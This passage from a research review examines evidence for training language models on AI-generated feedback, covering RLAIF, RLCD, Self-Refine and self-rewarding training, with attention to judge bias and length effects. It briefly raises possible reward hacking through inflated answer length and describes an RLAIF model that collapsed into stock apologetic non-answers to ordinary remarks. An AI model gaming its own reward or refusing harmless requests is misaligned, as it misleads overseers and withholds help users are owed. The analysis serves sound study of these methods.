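½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as e is below one half, most labels still go to the answer most people prefer, but by a smaller margin. With 62.7% agreement, e is 0.373 and the margin shrinks to about a quarter of its size, so measuring it equally well takes about 1/0.254², or 15 times, as many labels. The 92,000 comparisons would then be equivalent to about 6,000 human ones, which may well be enough to learn what makes a summary better.

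Much of the small labeller's error was probably harmless noise. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 XS, the small labeller, picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Averaging the two orders turns many of these verdicts into labels close to 50/50, which have little influence on training. The preference model trained on the small labeller's verdicts later matched human choices 66.4% of the time, more often than the labeller did. The two were tested on different pairs of summaries, and the preference model had an advantage because it was built on the SFT summariser, which had already learned from human-written summaries. Still, its higher agreement is what we would expect if training averaged out some of the noise.

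If the labeller has a systematic bias towards longer summaries, for example, the assistant will learn to write longer ones. This may partly explain the same-size model's result, since correcting for length cut its lead over an even split from 18 points to 9.

Agreement with people is also an unreliable guide to how useful a set of labels will be. In one experiment, changing only the labelling prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the assistant trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, which seems a strong effect for a two-point gain. Yet the preference model for the better assistant was less accurate than the one for the worse assistant (74.2% against 77.9%). On harmless dialogue, too, the preference model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices slightly better than the one trained on model labels (72.1% against 69.7%), but produced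 the less harmless assistant. Some of these reversals may be chance, since so few models were trained, but they are a good reason to have people rate the finished assistant instead of inferring its quality from the labels.

### The weak-baseline objection

Even a fair comparison of AI and human preference labels does not show that either is needed. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLAIF often looks good because its SFT baseline learned from poor examples. Many open-source projects used GPT-3.5 to write the example answers and the stronger GPT-4 to supply the preference labels, roles the paper calls the teacher and the critic. The RLAIF model therefore learned from GPT-4's judgments while the baseline did not, so any gain could come from GPT-4 instead of from reinforcement learning.

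Sharma and colleagues tested RLAIF on several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They fine-tuned each model on a teacher model's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used a critic model's labels on the other 90%. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most models, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's or Claude's own answers to all the prompts, with no feedback step, matched or beat RLAIF. When the critic also served as the teacher, the feedback step added little or nothing.

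Their explanation is that preference training can only reinforce answers the student already produces. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers are typically better than about 80% of the options and the student's are better than about 40%. Feedback moves the student towards the best of its own answers, which are still mediocre, while imitation brings it to the teacher's level. If the student sometimes gave better answers than the teacher, feedback could overtake imitation.

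No people rated any of these models. The critic from training, GPT-4 or Claude, also judged the evaluation, using the same prompt to compare each model with an older GPT-3 model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should favour RLAIF, because RLAIF was trained on the same judge's preferences, and that imitation still did as well or better. But the judge could also have favoured imitation, because a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers writes like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may rate its own style more highly. The evaluation also did not correct for length. The result is strong evidence that many published baselines were too weak, but weaker evidence that people would find the two methods equally good.

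The objection applies to part of Google's study. The SFT baseline learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and these were evidently not very good, since raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to them 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with a stronger baseline, PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on summaries written by PaLM 2 L. We therefore can't tell from the 71% figure how much of the gain came from feedback and how much came from having a better teacher than the Reddit users.

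Sharma and colleagues' finding does not affect the tie between RLAIF and RLHF, because both started from the same baseline. It also does little to weaken the result of the direct test on helpful dialogue, where the grader was the starting checkpoint and there was no stronger model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to recognise a detailed, insightful answer than to write one, so human preferences can contain information that human-written examples lack.

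### RLAIF rated by people and by GPT-4

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had people and GPT-4 rate the same kind of RLAIF output. Their method, RLCD, uses no labeller. It asks a model for one answer with a prompt such as "harmless response" and another with "harmful response", and automatically labels the first as preferred. For comparison, they rebuilt the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, since Anthropic's code and models were not public. The assistant was always Meta's LLaMA-7B, and either that model or the larger LLaMA-30B wrote and labelled the training pairs.

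Workers from Surge AI compared 200 pairs of answers for each row of the table on a scale from 1 to 8, and were told to go with their first reaction. The scores for the two methods add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. GPT-4 chose a winner in 1,000 pairs without scoring the answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4 and the human rater chose the same winner among the 200 pairs that people rated, excluding those where GPT-4 gave no clear choice.

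| Labelling model | Quality rated | People, RLCD / RLAIF | GPT-4, RLCD / RLAIF | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% / 15.2% | 76.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness on harmful prompts | 4.64 / 4.36 | 71.0% / 29.0% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% / 14.6% | 74.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% / 21.5% | 77.5% |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% / 39.7% | 75.4% |
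| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness on harmful prompts | 4.50 / 4.50 | 55.3% / 44.7% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% / 52.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Story outlines | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% / 64.1% | 59.0% |

When LLaMA-7B did the labelling, both human raters and GPT-4 found RLAIF clearly worse than RLCD on most measures. With LLaMA-30B, people saw little difference between the methods and rated RLAIF's story outlines as equal or slightly worse, while GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF's outlines. The two measures are not quite comparable, because a few strong human preferences for RLCD could outweigh many slight ones for RLAIF. But GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 59% of individual outlines, which is low however the scores are added up. GPT-4 was most reliable when one answer was obviously better, so it helped least in close cases, where a judge is most needed.

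This is weaker evidence about RLAIF than Google's study because the researchers who rebuilt the RLAIF baseline were promoting a rival method, gave the labeller no worked examples although Anthropic had used some, and did not train a model on human labels. When they gave the labeller Anthropic's examples in an extra test, GPT-4 rated the RLAIF model with LLaMA-30B labels as more harmless than RLCD (57.9% to 42.1%) but less helpful (43.1% to 56.9%). The model had collapsed into a stock reply, and answered even a remark about a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta by apologising that it was not sure how to help. Google's harmless rate could not have detected this kind of failure.

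Yang and colleagues also compared their preference models with 2,000 of Anthropic's human labels. On harmlessness, the RLAIF model based on LLaMA-7B matched the human labels only 35.6% of the time and the one based on LLaMA-30B 45.7%, both worse than guessing. If the human labels were a good guide to harm, training with these preference models should have made the assistants more harmful. The assistant trained with LLaMA-7B labels did perform poorly, but the researchers judged that the one trained with LLaMA-30B labels did reasonably well, and the human ratings in the table support this.

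They offer several explanations, including errors in the human labels and small models reacting to the word "harmful" in the instructions. Human labels that rewarded evasive replies probably contributed too. Several of the labelling instructions asked for helpful answers or warned against preachy ones, so a labeller that followed these instructions would often have disagreed with those labels.

### Newer comparisons

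Later studies have compared model labels with human labels using much smaller labellers, but with models as the judges. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of Anthropic's human preference data and had it label the rest. Larger models trained on its labels scored as well as or better than models trained on the human labels for the same pairs. Labellers with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as OPT-125M, which in some cases did better than GPT-4 given instructions but no training on the task.

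This supports the idea that a small labeller can be useful. Tao and Li found that when the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time, so some of its apparent errors were human errors. But unlike Google's PaLM 2 XS, it had learned the task from human labels, which makes it closer to an ordinary preference model that smooths out human noise than to a substitute for human judgment. The main evaluation used a separate reward model as the judge. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of assistant on 100 prompts and rated them about even, but with so few prompts the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

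In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) went further by giving more weight to pairs where the small labeller was confident. If it scores the two answers s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the higher, the pair's weight is 2/(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))) − 1, which is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows. They report that their method, with human labels for only 20% of the data, outperformed ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it. Giving less weight to doubtful pairs is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it cannot remove bias from the pairs that the labeller scores with confidence.

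A form of the weak-baseline objection also applies to their measure, which counts how often a reward model scores the trained model's answer above the SFT model's. The SFT models differed because each learned from the answers its own labeller preferred. If the small labeller picked worse examples, its SFT model would be easier to beat, and the gain would look larger. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Having human raters compare the final models head to head would settle whether the gain is real.

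Developers also no longer treat human and model labels as strict alternatives. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from adding model labels to human ones. The summariser trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines the two more closely. People check some labels with the help of strong models, and those labels then guide a model that labels much more data. Lambert notes that the same model-judging tools that made preference labels cheap also made large-scale evaluation cheap. Human raters made the comparison in Google's study convincing, but this saving makes it tempting to drop them.

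## GPT-4 preferences and author ratings in Self-Refine

Self-Refine got most of its scores from GPT-4, and the paper's authors checked some of them by rating outputs themselves, whereas Google's RLAIF study relied on outside raters. Both GPT-4 and the authors usually preferred the rewritten outputs, so the method probably improved them by the standards of these tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain, and the headline average of about 20 points combines measurements that have little in common.

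### The loop step by step

Madaan and colleagues use one model, M, throughout and change only the prompt. If x is the request, each p is a prompt and ‖ means joining pieces of text, the steps are:

Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

Feedback: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

Rewrite: y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

The rewriting prompt includes every earlier version and its feedback, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or sooner if the feedback indicates nothing needs changing. In the main experiments, each prompt also contains worked examples of drafts, criticisms or rewrites, which are the only human guidance in the loop. The example criticisms name a specific fault and a way to fix it.

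For dialogue, the model grades each reply from 1 to 3 on ten qualities, including relevance, informativeness and safety. In one worked example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the reply calls it a great way to socialise and stay active. The reply scores 20 out of 30, losing marks because it contains no information about the game. The revised reply recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube.

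The dialogue loop runs for up to three rounds and returns the rewrite with the highest total score. It never returns the first draft, even if the model scored that draft highest. Scores can fall between rounds. When the model invented acronyms, a similar task, it scored its successive attempts for one title 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from choosing the best of several versions.

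### Seven tasks on one scale

The Self-Refine abstract reports an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The table groups those tasks by scoring method and gives the average gain across GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Task | How scored | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | GPT-4's preference | 32.1 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | GPT-4's preference | 28.6 |
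| Acronyms | GPT-4's preference | 16.8 |
| Code readability | Share of variables that GPT-4 considers well named | 26.0 |
| Sentences containing 20–30 given words | Word coverage and GPT-4's preference | 37.1 |
| Code optimisation | Share of programs made faster | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | Share of problems solved | 0.1 |

Self-Refine's average gain across all seven tasks is 21 points. It is 28 points for the five tasks that GPT-4 scored at least partly, and 3.5 for the two that were scored mechanically, so the overall average depends mostly on GPT-4's judgment. This does not prove that GPT-4 inflated the gains, since it may be easier for a model to improve a chatty reply than to find an error in a calculation.

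The gains are also in different units. In mathematics, a gain of 10 points would mean that the model solved 10 more problems in every 100. In dialogue, the "base" and "refined" scores are shares of the same comparisons, so a one-point rise in one share lowers the other by a point and changes the gap by two. GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its first drafts won 25.4%, which the paper reports as a gain of 49.2 points. The refined replies' share is 24.6 points above an even split.

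This scoring also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Madaan and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes has a lower base score than weaker models, and suggest that refinement brings out ability missing from its first drafts. In the preference tasks, however, a low base score only means that the drafts often lost to their own rewrites, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's drafts were worse than GPT-3.5's.

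None of the seven tasks in Self-Refine measured ethics or safety, so its results are not evidence about a model's values. Safety is one of the ten qualities on the dialogue checklist, but the paper reports no separate result for it. The loop has no built-in standard of good behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that someone could use prompts to steer a model towards more harmful text. Anthropic had used critique and revision to remove harm, whereas Self-Refine tested whether a similar process improves quality.

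### GPT-4 as writer, critic and judge

On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the refined reply in 63.6% of comparisons when GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, 59.9% when ChatGPT did and 74.6% when GPT-4 did. In the last case, GPT-4 drafted, criticised and rewrote the reply, then judged the result. The gain was largest where the judge was least independent, as one would expect if GPT-4 favoured its own output.

The usual form of self-preference, the subject of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, cannot by itself explain this, because GPT-4 wrote both replies and a general bias toward its own style would help the draft as much as the rewrite. The more plausible concern is that GPT-4 has the same biases as critic and as judge. If it overrates follow-up questions, for example, it will suggest them in its feedback, add them in the rewrite, and then prefer the rewrite for including them.

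GPT-4 may also be better at refining. Refining requires a model to identify what is wrong with a reply and then use its own feedback to fix it, and weaker models can fail at both steps. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often could not produce feedback in the required format. When the researchers supplied the feedback, Vicuna-13B often repeated its earlier answer or invented a conversation. GPT-4's higher win rate could come from better refinement, from preferences it shares with itself as judge, or from both, and its own judgments are not enough to tell which.

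Self-Refine's main text names GPT-4 as the judge, and the paper prints its judging prompt, but an appendix on dialogue describes GPT-3.5 as the automatic judge. That description may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment. If the appendix is right, the model judging its own work was GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, and GPT-3.5's win rate of 63.6% was not unusually high.

### Blind ratings by the authors

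The authors also compared outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which was refined. The paper reports a sample of 150 examples per task, most with one rating each.

| Task | Refined preferred | Draft preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |
| Sentiment reversal | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| Code readability | 50.0% | 3.0% | 47.0% |

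The authors preferred the refined dialogue reply in 47.6% of cases and the original in 19.7%, with the rest undecided. The refined replies' win rate is 64% if each undecided case counts as half a win and 71% if those cases are dropped. The choice matters even more for acronyms, where the two methods give 66% and 79%. By either method, the authors clearly preferred the refined version.

GPT-4's dialogue percentages add up to 100 for every model, so they contain no ties, although the printed prompt allowed the answers "both" and "neither". They are therefore best compared with the 70.8%. In a separate test on Llama 2 70B, for which the paper reports ties, refined replies won 20.4% of comparisons, drafts won 11.2%, and the two were equally good in 54.6%. The refined replies led by only 9.2 points, but they won 65% of the comparisons that had a winner, about the same share as in the main experiment.

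The table of author ratings does not name the model that wrote the outputs, but for dialogue the appendix breaks down ratings of 100 randomly chosen conversations by model. Refined replies won 36 times for GPT-3.5, 48 for ChatGPT and 54 for GPT-4, while drafts won 23, 18 and 16 times. The totals, 138 wins for refined replies and 57 for drafts, are 47.6% and 19.7% of 290, which matches the published percentages. The dialogue result seems to combine all three models and to rest on about 290 ratings instead of 150. The ChatGPT figures contain a mistake, because with 50 ties they add up to 116, more than the 100 conversations rated. With 24 ties, the combined total would be exactly 290.

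The breakdown also allows a direct comparison with GPT-4's verdicts. Dropping the ties avoids the misprint.

| Model that wrote and refined the replies | Refined wins, GPT-4 judging | Refined wins, authors judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| ChatGPT | 59.9% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4 | 74.6% | 77.1% |

The authors also favoured refinement most strongly when GPT-4 did the refining. If GPT-4's high score had come mostly from the judge and refiner having the same preferences, the authors should have favoured its refinements noticeably less than GPT-4 did, but they did not. A moderate bias is still possible, because each model had only 59 to 70 decided comparisons, which gives the authors' ratings a margin of error of 10 to 12 points.

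The authors were not independent raters either, since they were testing their own method. According to the appendix, they judged the replies on the same ten qualities that the feedback step used. They also observed that the refined replies were generally more elaborate. Blinding does not help much if the refined reply is usually the longer one, and Self-Refine did not correct the authors' ratings or GPT-4's for length.

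The readability result is harder to interpret. According to the method description, the loop starts from deliberately difficult competition code, with no first draft by the model. If the authors compared the refined programs with that original code, the 50% to 3% preference for the refined programs shows that the model could tidy messy code, which is a less demanding test than improving its own writing.

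### A second model as judge

Madaan and colleagues concede that GPT-4 "might inherently favor self-refined outputs", so they had Claude 2 judge GPT-4's outputs again. Claude 2 counts as a held-out judge because it came from another company, Anthropic, and had no part in the refinement loop. The table shows how often the refined output won, excluding ties.

| Task | GPT-4 judging | Claude 2 judging | Authors judging |
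|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74.6% | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment reversal | 90.5% | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Acronyms | 64.8% | 60.6% | 78.6% |

The first two columns and the authors' dialogue figure are for outputs from GPT-4, but the paper does not identify the model behind the authors' other two figures. Claude 2 preferred the refined outputs less often than GPT-4 did on all three tasks, by 4 to 7 points. GPT-4 may therefore have had a small bias towards its own revisions, although two judges can differ this much for other reasons. Most of the preference for refined outputs remains in Claude 2's figures.

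In the sentiment reversal task, a model rewrites a positive review as a negative one, or the reverse, and the judge picks the version closer to the target sentiment. An ordinary sentiment classifier labeled the first drafts as already having the right sentiment. The rewrites mostly made it more extreme. In one example, GPT-4 first called the food "atrocious", then "abysmal" and a "nightmare", and finally "absolutely revolting". A judge could correctly pick the last version as the most negative even if it isn't a better review.

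### What 82% agreement can hide

To justify using GPT-4 as a judge, Self-Refine reports a "high correlation" with human preferences of 82% for sentiment reversal, 68% for acronyms and 71% for dialogue. It does not define the measure. The most natural reading is that each percentage is the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and a person made the same choice.

The 82% agreement on sentiment presumably covers only pairs where both GPT-4 and the authors picked a winner. GPT-4 named no winner in 45% to 61% of sentiment pairs, depending on the model, while the authors were undecided in fewer than 4%. If the rated pairs were typical and ties had counted as ordinary choices, agreement could not have exceeded about 58%. The 82% would then show that GPT-4 usually picked the same side as people, but not that it could tell when a difference was too small to matter.

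Some agreement also comes from both judges usually preferring the refined version. On dialogue, GPT-4 chose it about 66% of the time on average across the three models, and the authors chose it 71% of the time when they made a choice. Two judges with those rates who paid no attention to the individual replies would still agree in

0.66 × 0.71 + 0.34 × 0.29 = 0.57

of cases. The reported 71% is 14 points above that. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Fleiss's, would be about 0.33.

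Two people rated 50 of GPT-4's outputs for each task in Self-Refine. Kappa between them was 0.53 for dialogue, 0.61 for sentiment reversal, and 0.75 for both acronyms and readability. The dialogue comparison is approximate because the human figure may include ties, but it suggests GPT-4 was a poorer substitute for a second human rater than the 71% figure implies.

GPT-4 and the authors could agree often because they share a bias, such as favouring more elaborate replies, and a high agreement rate would not reveal it. Low agreement on individual pairs doesn't necessarily make the average wrong, because disagreements can cancel out. That seems to have happened with dialogue, where the two overall win rates are close.

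### Testing the feedback and the extra attempts

The researchers also tested whether the criticism itself was useful. They replaced the specific feedback with generic advice, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or removed it and let the model keep rewriting.

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
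| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Only the sentiment results show a clear benefit. With 250 acronyms, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 9 points, so even the drop from 56.4 to 48.0 could be due to chance. The code differences are also within the margin of error for 1,000 programs.

Madaan and colleagues explain that the score for sentiment was 0 because, without feedback, the model had no clear instruction about what to change. It repeated its text or made unrelated edits that didn't improve the first draft. Removing the feedback had also removed the direction to make the review more positive or negative. The drop from 43.2 to 31.2 with generic feedback is better evidence than the 0 that specific criticism helps. This result contrasts with Constitutional AI, where large models produced equally harmless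 rewrites without writing a critique first.

In a sample of dialogue replies, the researchers found incorrect feedback in 25% of cases and overly generic feedback in 30%. The rewrite introduced a new problem in 20%. The model often ignored bad feedback, which helps explain how the final replies could improve even though so much of the feedback was poor.

Another possible explanation for the gains is that Self-Refine gets more attempts. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT write four fresh answers and found that people preferred the refined output to all four on both sentiment reversal and acronyms. The test is demanding because one better answer among the four is enough to beat the refined output. Luck from repeated sampling is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two tasks, but the paper shows no such test for dialogue. The amount of computation also differed, since a draft followed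 by four rounds of feedback and rewriting takes nine calls to the model, while four fresh answers take four.

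## GPT-4 win rates in self-rewarding training

Self-Refine improved one answer at a time, and its authors' ratings and a second model judge broadly supported GPT-4's verdicts. Self-rewarding training changes the model itself, and the evidence for it relies more on GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues reported that their model's AlpacaEval win rate doubled over two rounds of training on its own scores. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and the reported win rates do not correct for this. When other researchers repeated the method and corrected for length, some found a substantial gain and others found almost none.

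### Training from M1 to M3

Yuan and colleagues drew their starting data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The 3,200 example answers were ones people had ranked highest. The SFT baseline, trained only on those answers, generated the gradings, each a short justification followed by a score. The researchers used 1,630 gradings that agreed with the human rankings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on both sets to produce M1.

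Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then wrote new prompts. M1 wrote and graded four answers to each, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair unless their scores were equal. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and graded answers in the same way, and training it on 6,942 new pairs produced M3.

The grading prompt awards up to five points, one at a time. An answer earns the first for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth requires a clear, comprehensive answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth requires an expert answer with nothing superfluous. This scale may have encouraged longer answers, because they can more easily meet the coverage criteria and only the fifth point clearly penalises padding.

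How often the SFT baseline ranked pairs of answers as people had depended heavily on the wording of the scale. It matched the human rankings 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with an earlier prompt that described five bands of quality.

The model's own rewards also depended on human rankings. Without the human-checked gradings, its scores bunched around 4, and the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs. The resulting models still beat the SFT baseline but lagged far behind M2 and M3. The rewards improved the model only when training contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. Fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without any rejected answers, produced no improvement over the baseline (29% wins against 30% losses).

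### Judges at each stage

| Decision | Judge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers to reward | M1, then M2 | Five-point scale |
| Which checkpoint to keep | Claude 2 | AlpacaEval's comparison prompt |
| Which model wins on 256 test prompts | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval's comparison prompt |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GPT-4 | Comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers |
| MT-Bench score | GPT-4 | Grades out of 10 |
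| Human check on 50 instructions | The authors | Blind comparison, majority vote |

GPT-4 set no rewards and comes from a different company than Llama 2, so a bias towards its own style would not obviously favour the trained model. But its evaluation was not completely separate from training, because checkpoints were chosen using the same comparison prompt that GPT-4 later used for the head-to-head results. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 used that prompt to compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. If the prompt leads both judges to favour longer answers, Claude 2 would have kept checkpoints that GPT-4 was also likely to favour.

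This effect is probably small, because choosing among a few checkpoints gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a judge than training on thousands of the judge's verdicts. The bigger worry is that the judges used for training, selection and evaluation may all overvalue long responses.

### Win rates and answer length

The AlpacaEval win rate and the average length of the answers rose together.

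| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | Not reported | Not reported | 6.85 |
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 6.78 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 7.01 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 7.25 |

The next table gives GPT-4's verdicts on the 256 test prompts. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
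| M1 against SFT baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% | 50% |
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% | 72% |
| M2 against SFT baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% | 67% |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 68% |
| M3 against SFT baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% | 76% |

Except in the first row, where the result is even, these leads are much larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. GPT-4 clearly preferred each new model to the last, but the reason is less clear.

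AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 2,049 characters, according to Dubois and colleagues. M1's answers were about half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, and M3's were about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have affected the results. They reported only raw win rates because they published a few months before the length-controlled win rate appeared.

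Prompting experiments by Dubois and colleagues give a rough idea of how much answer length could affect win rates. Claude 2.1's raw win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when they asked it for as much detail as possible. That is a gain of 8.7 points without any training, compared with 10.5 points between M1 and M3. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started at 9.2% and so was closer to M1, rose only to 12.8%. If M1 had responded to length as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, length would explain about a third of the gain between M1 and M3. This is only a guide, because the two models' answers may not have lengthened by the same amount.

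Length is a bigger problem for the abstract's claim that M3 outperforms GPT-4 0613. GPT-4 0613's raw win rate was 15.8%, compared with 20.44% for M3, but its answers averaged only 1,140 characters, less than half the length of M3's. Dubois and colleagues' length correction raises GPT-4 0613's win rate to 30.2%. The same correction would probably lower M3's win rate, because M3 wrote longer answers than the opponent, so M3's lead would very likely disappear.

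The MT-Bench gain was smaller and uneven. From the SFT baseline to M3, the average score rose from 8.60 to 9.10 in writing, roleplay, the humanities, science and information extraction, but only from 3.93 to 4.17 in maths, coding and reasoning. Within the second group, the reasoning score fell from 5.30 to 4.80, although ten questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. AlpacaEval's maths and logic questions showed no improvement, and scores on some fixed-answer tests fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

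### Author ratings of 50 instructions

The paper's authors were the only human judges of the models' answers. They took 50 instructions at random from the 256 test prompts and paired the SFT baseline's answer with the answers from M1, M2 and M3. Three authors judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. They favored the trained model over the baseline more with each round, matching the trend in GPT-4's judgments.

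A sample of 50 can detect a large difference. If people's verdicts had split exactly as GPT-4's did, M3's win rate against the baseline would be 76%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and M2's would be 67%, with a margin of about 10 points. Both ranges are above 50%, which indicates a real lead.

But the sample is too small to confirm that each round improved on the last. The two win rates differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That margin may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same instructions, but the authors never compared M2 and M3 directly. The claim that M3 beats M2 therefore rests mainly on GPT-4's judgments.

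Using three raters per pair makes each verdict steadier, but it does not increase the number of instructions tested or remove a preference that all three share. As with Self-Refine's author ratings, the raters could still see how long the answers were, even though the models' names were hidden. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length sways human votes as well as model judges, though not in the same way. The authors' agreement with GPT-4 therefore makes it more likely that people would prefer M3's answers, but does not show that they would prefer them at equal length.

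### Whether the model became a better judge

The other main claim is that the model's judgment improved along with its answers, so that each round would supply better training data for the next. Yuan and colleagues tested this against human rankings of Open Assistant answers that they had kept out of training. The SFT baseline agreed with the human ordering of a pair 65.1% of the time, M1 78.7%, M2 80.4% and M3 81.7%.

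Most of this improvement came before any self-rewarding. Fine-tuning on the human-checked gradings added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of training on the model's own scores added 3. The test set had 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 answers per instruction, which suggests about 190 instructions and 500 to 600 pairs. That would put the margin of error on each figure at a little over 3 points. The 3-point gain is less likely to be chance than this margin implies, because every model judged the same pairs and the other four measures of agreement also rose between M1 and M3. A small improvement is plausible, but one experiment of this size cannot establish it firmly.

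The 81.7% pairwise accuracy may also overstate how well M3 judged responses. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1. If no scores are tied and a judge orders a share p of pairs correctly, tau is 2p − 1, which would be 0.63 here, but the reported value is 0.324. One possible explanation is that the 81.7% excludes pairs that the model scored equally, which would be common on a five-point scale. M3 reproduced the complete human ranking for only 14.3% of instructions.

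The test of the model as a judge also used answers written by people, whereas during training the model graded its own. A model could rank human answers well and still overrate a habit of its own, such as giving too much detail.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations on one base model. They did not evaluate safety, so the win rates provide no evidence that the model became less harmful. They did not establish whether reward hacking could occur in their setup, and they acknowledge that using language models for both rewards and final evaluation needs closer analysis. The growth in answer length could be reward hacking if M1 and M2 graded longer answers higher than they deserved.

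### Meta-Rewarding and training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix two of these weaknesses, the growth in length and the lack of direct training for the judge. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' grading data, then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each.

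In each round, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each answer 11 times. In a third role, as "meta-judge", it then took the answer whose grades varied most, compared its gradings of that answer in pairs, and chose the more accurate one in each pair. The gradings that did best and worst formed a DPO pair, which trained the model to grade. The researchers trained the judge this way only in the first two rounds.

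To control length, they treated answers with similar scores as equally good. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

(1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min,

where ρ sets how wide the top group is. With scores between 3 and 5 and ρ = 0.4, any answer scoring 4.2 or more qualifies. The rejected answer is the longest one in a matching group at the bottom. Average length barely changed over the four rounds, from 1,943 characters after the initial fine-tuning to 2,003.

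The next table compares the original Llama 3 8B Instruct with the final model and shows who supplied the verdicts.

| Check | Verdicts from | Original model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 | 22.9% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 8.12 | 8.29 |
| Judge's agreement on pairs with a clear GPT-4 preference | GPT-4 | 56.0% | 57.4% |
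| Judge's agreement on pairs it selected itself | GPT-4 | 55.8% | 64.5% |
| Judge's agreement with Open Assistant rankings | People | 62.8% | 63.0% |

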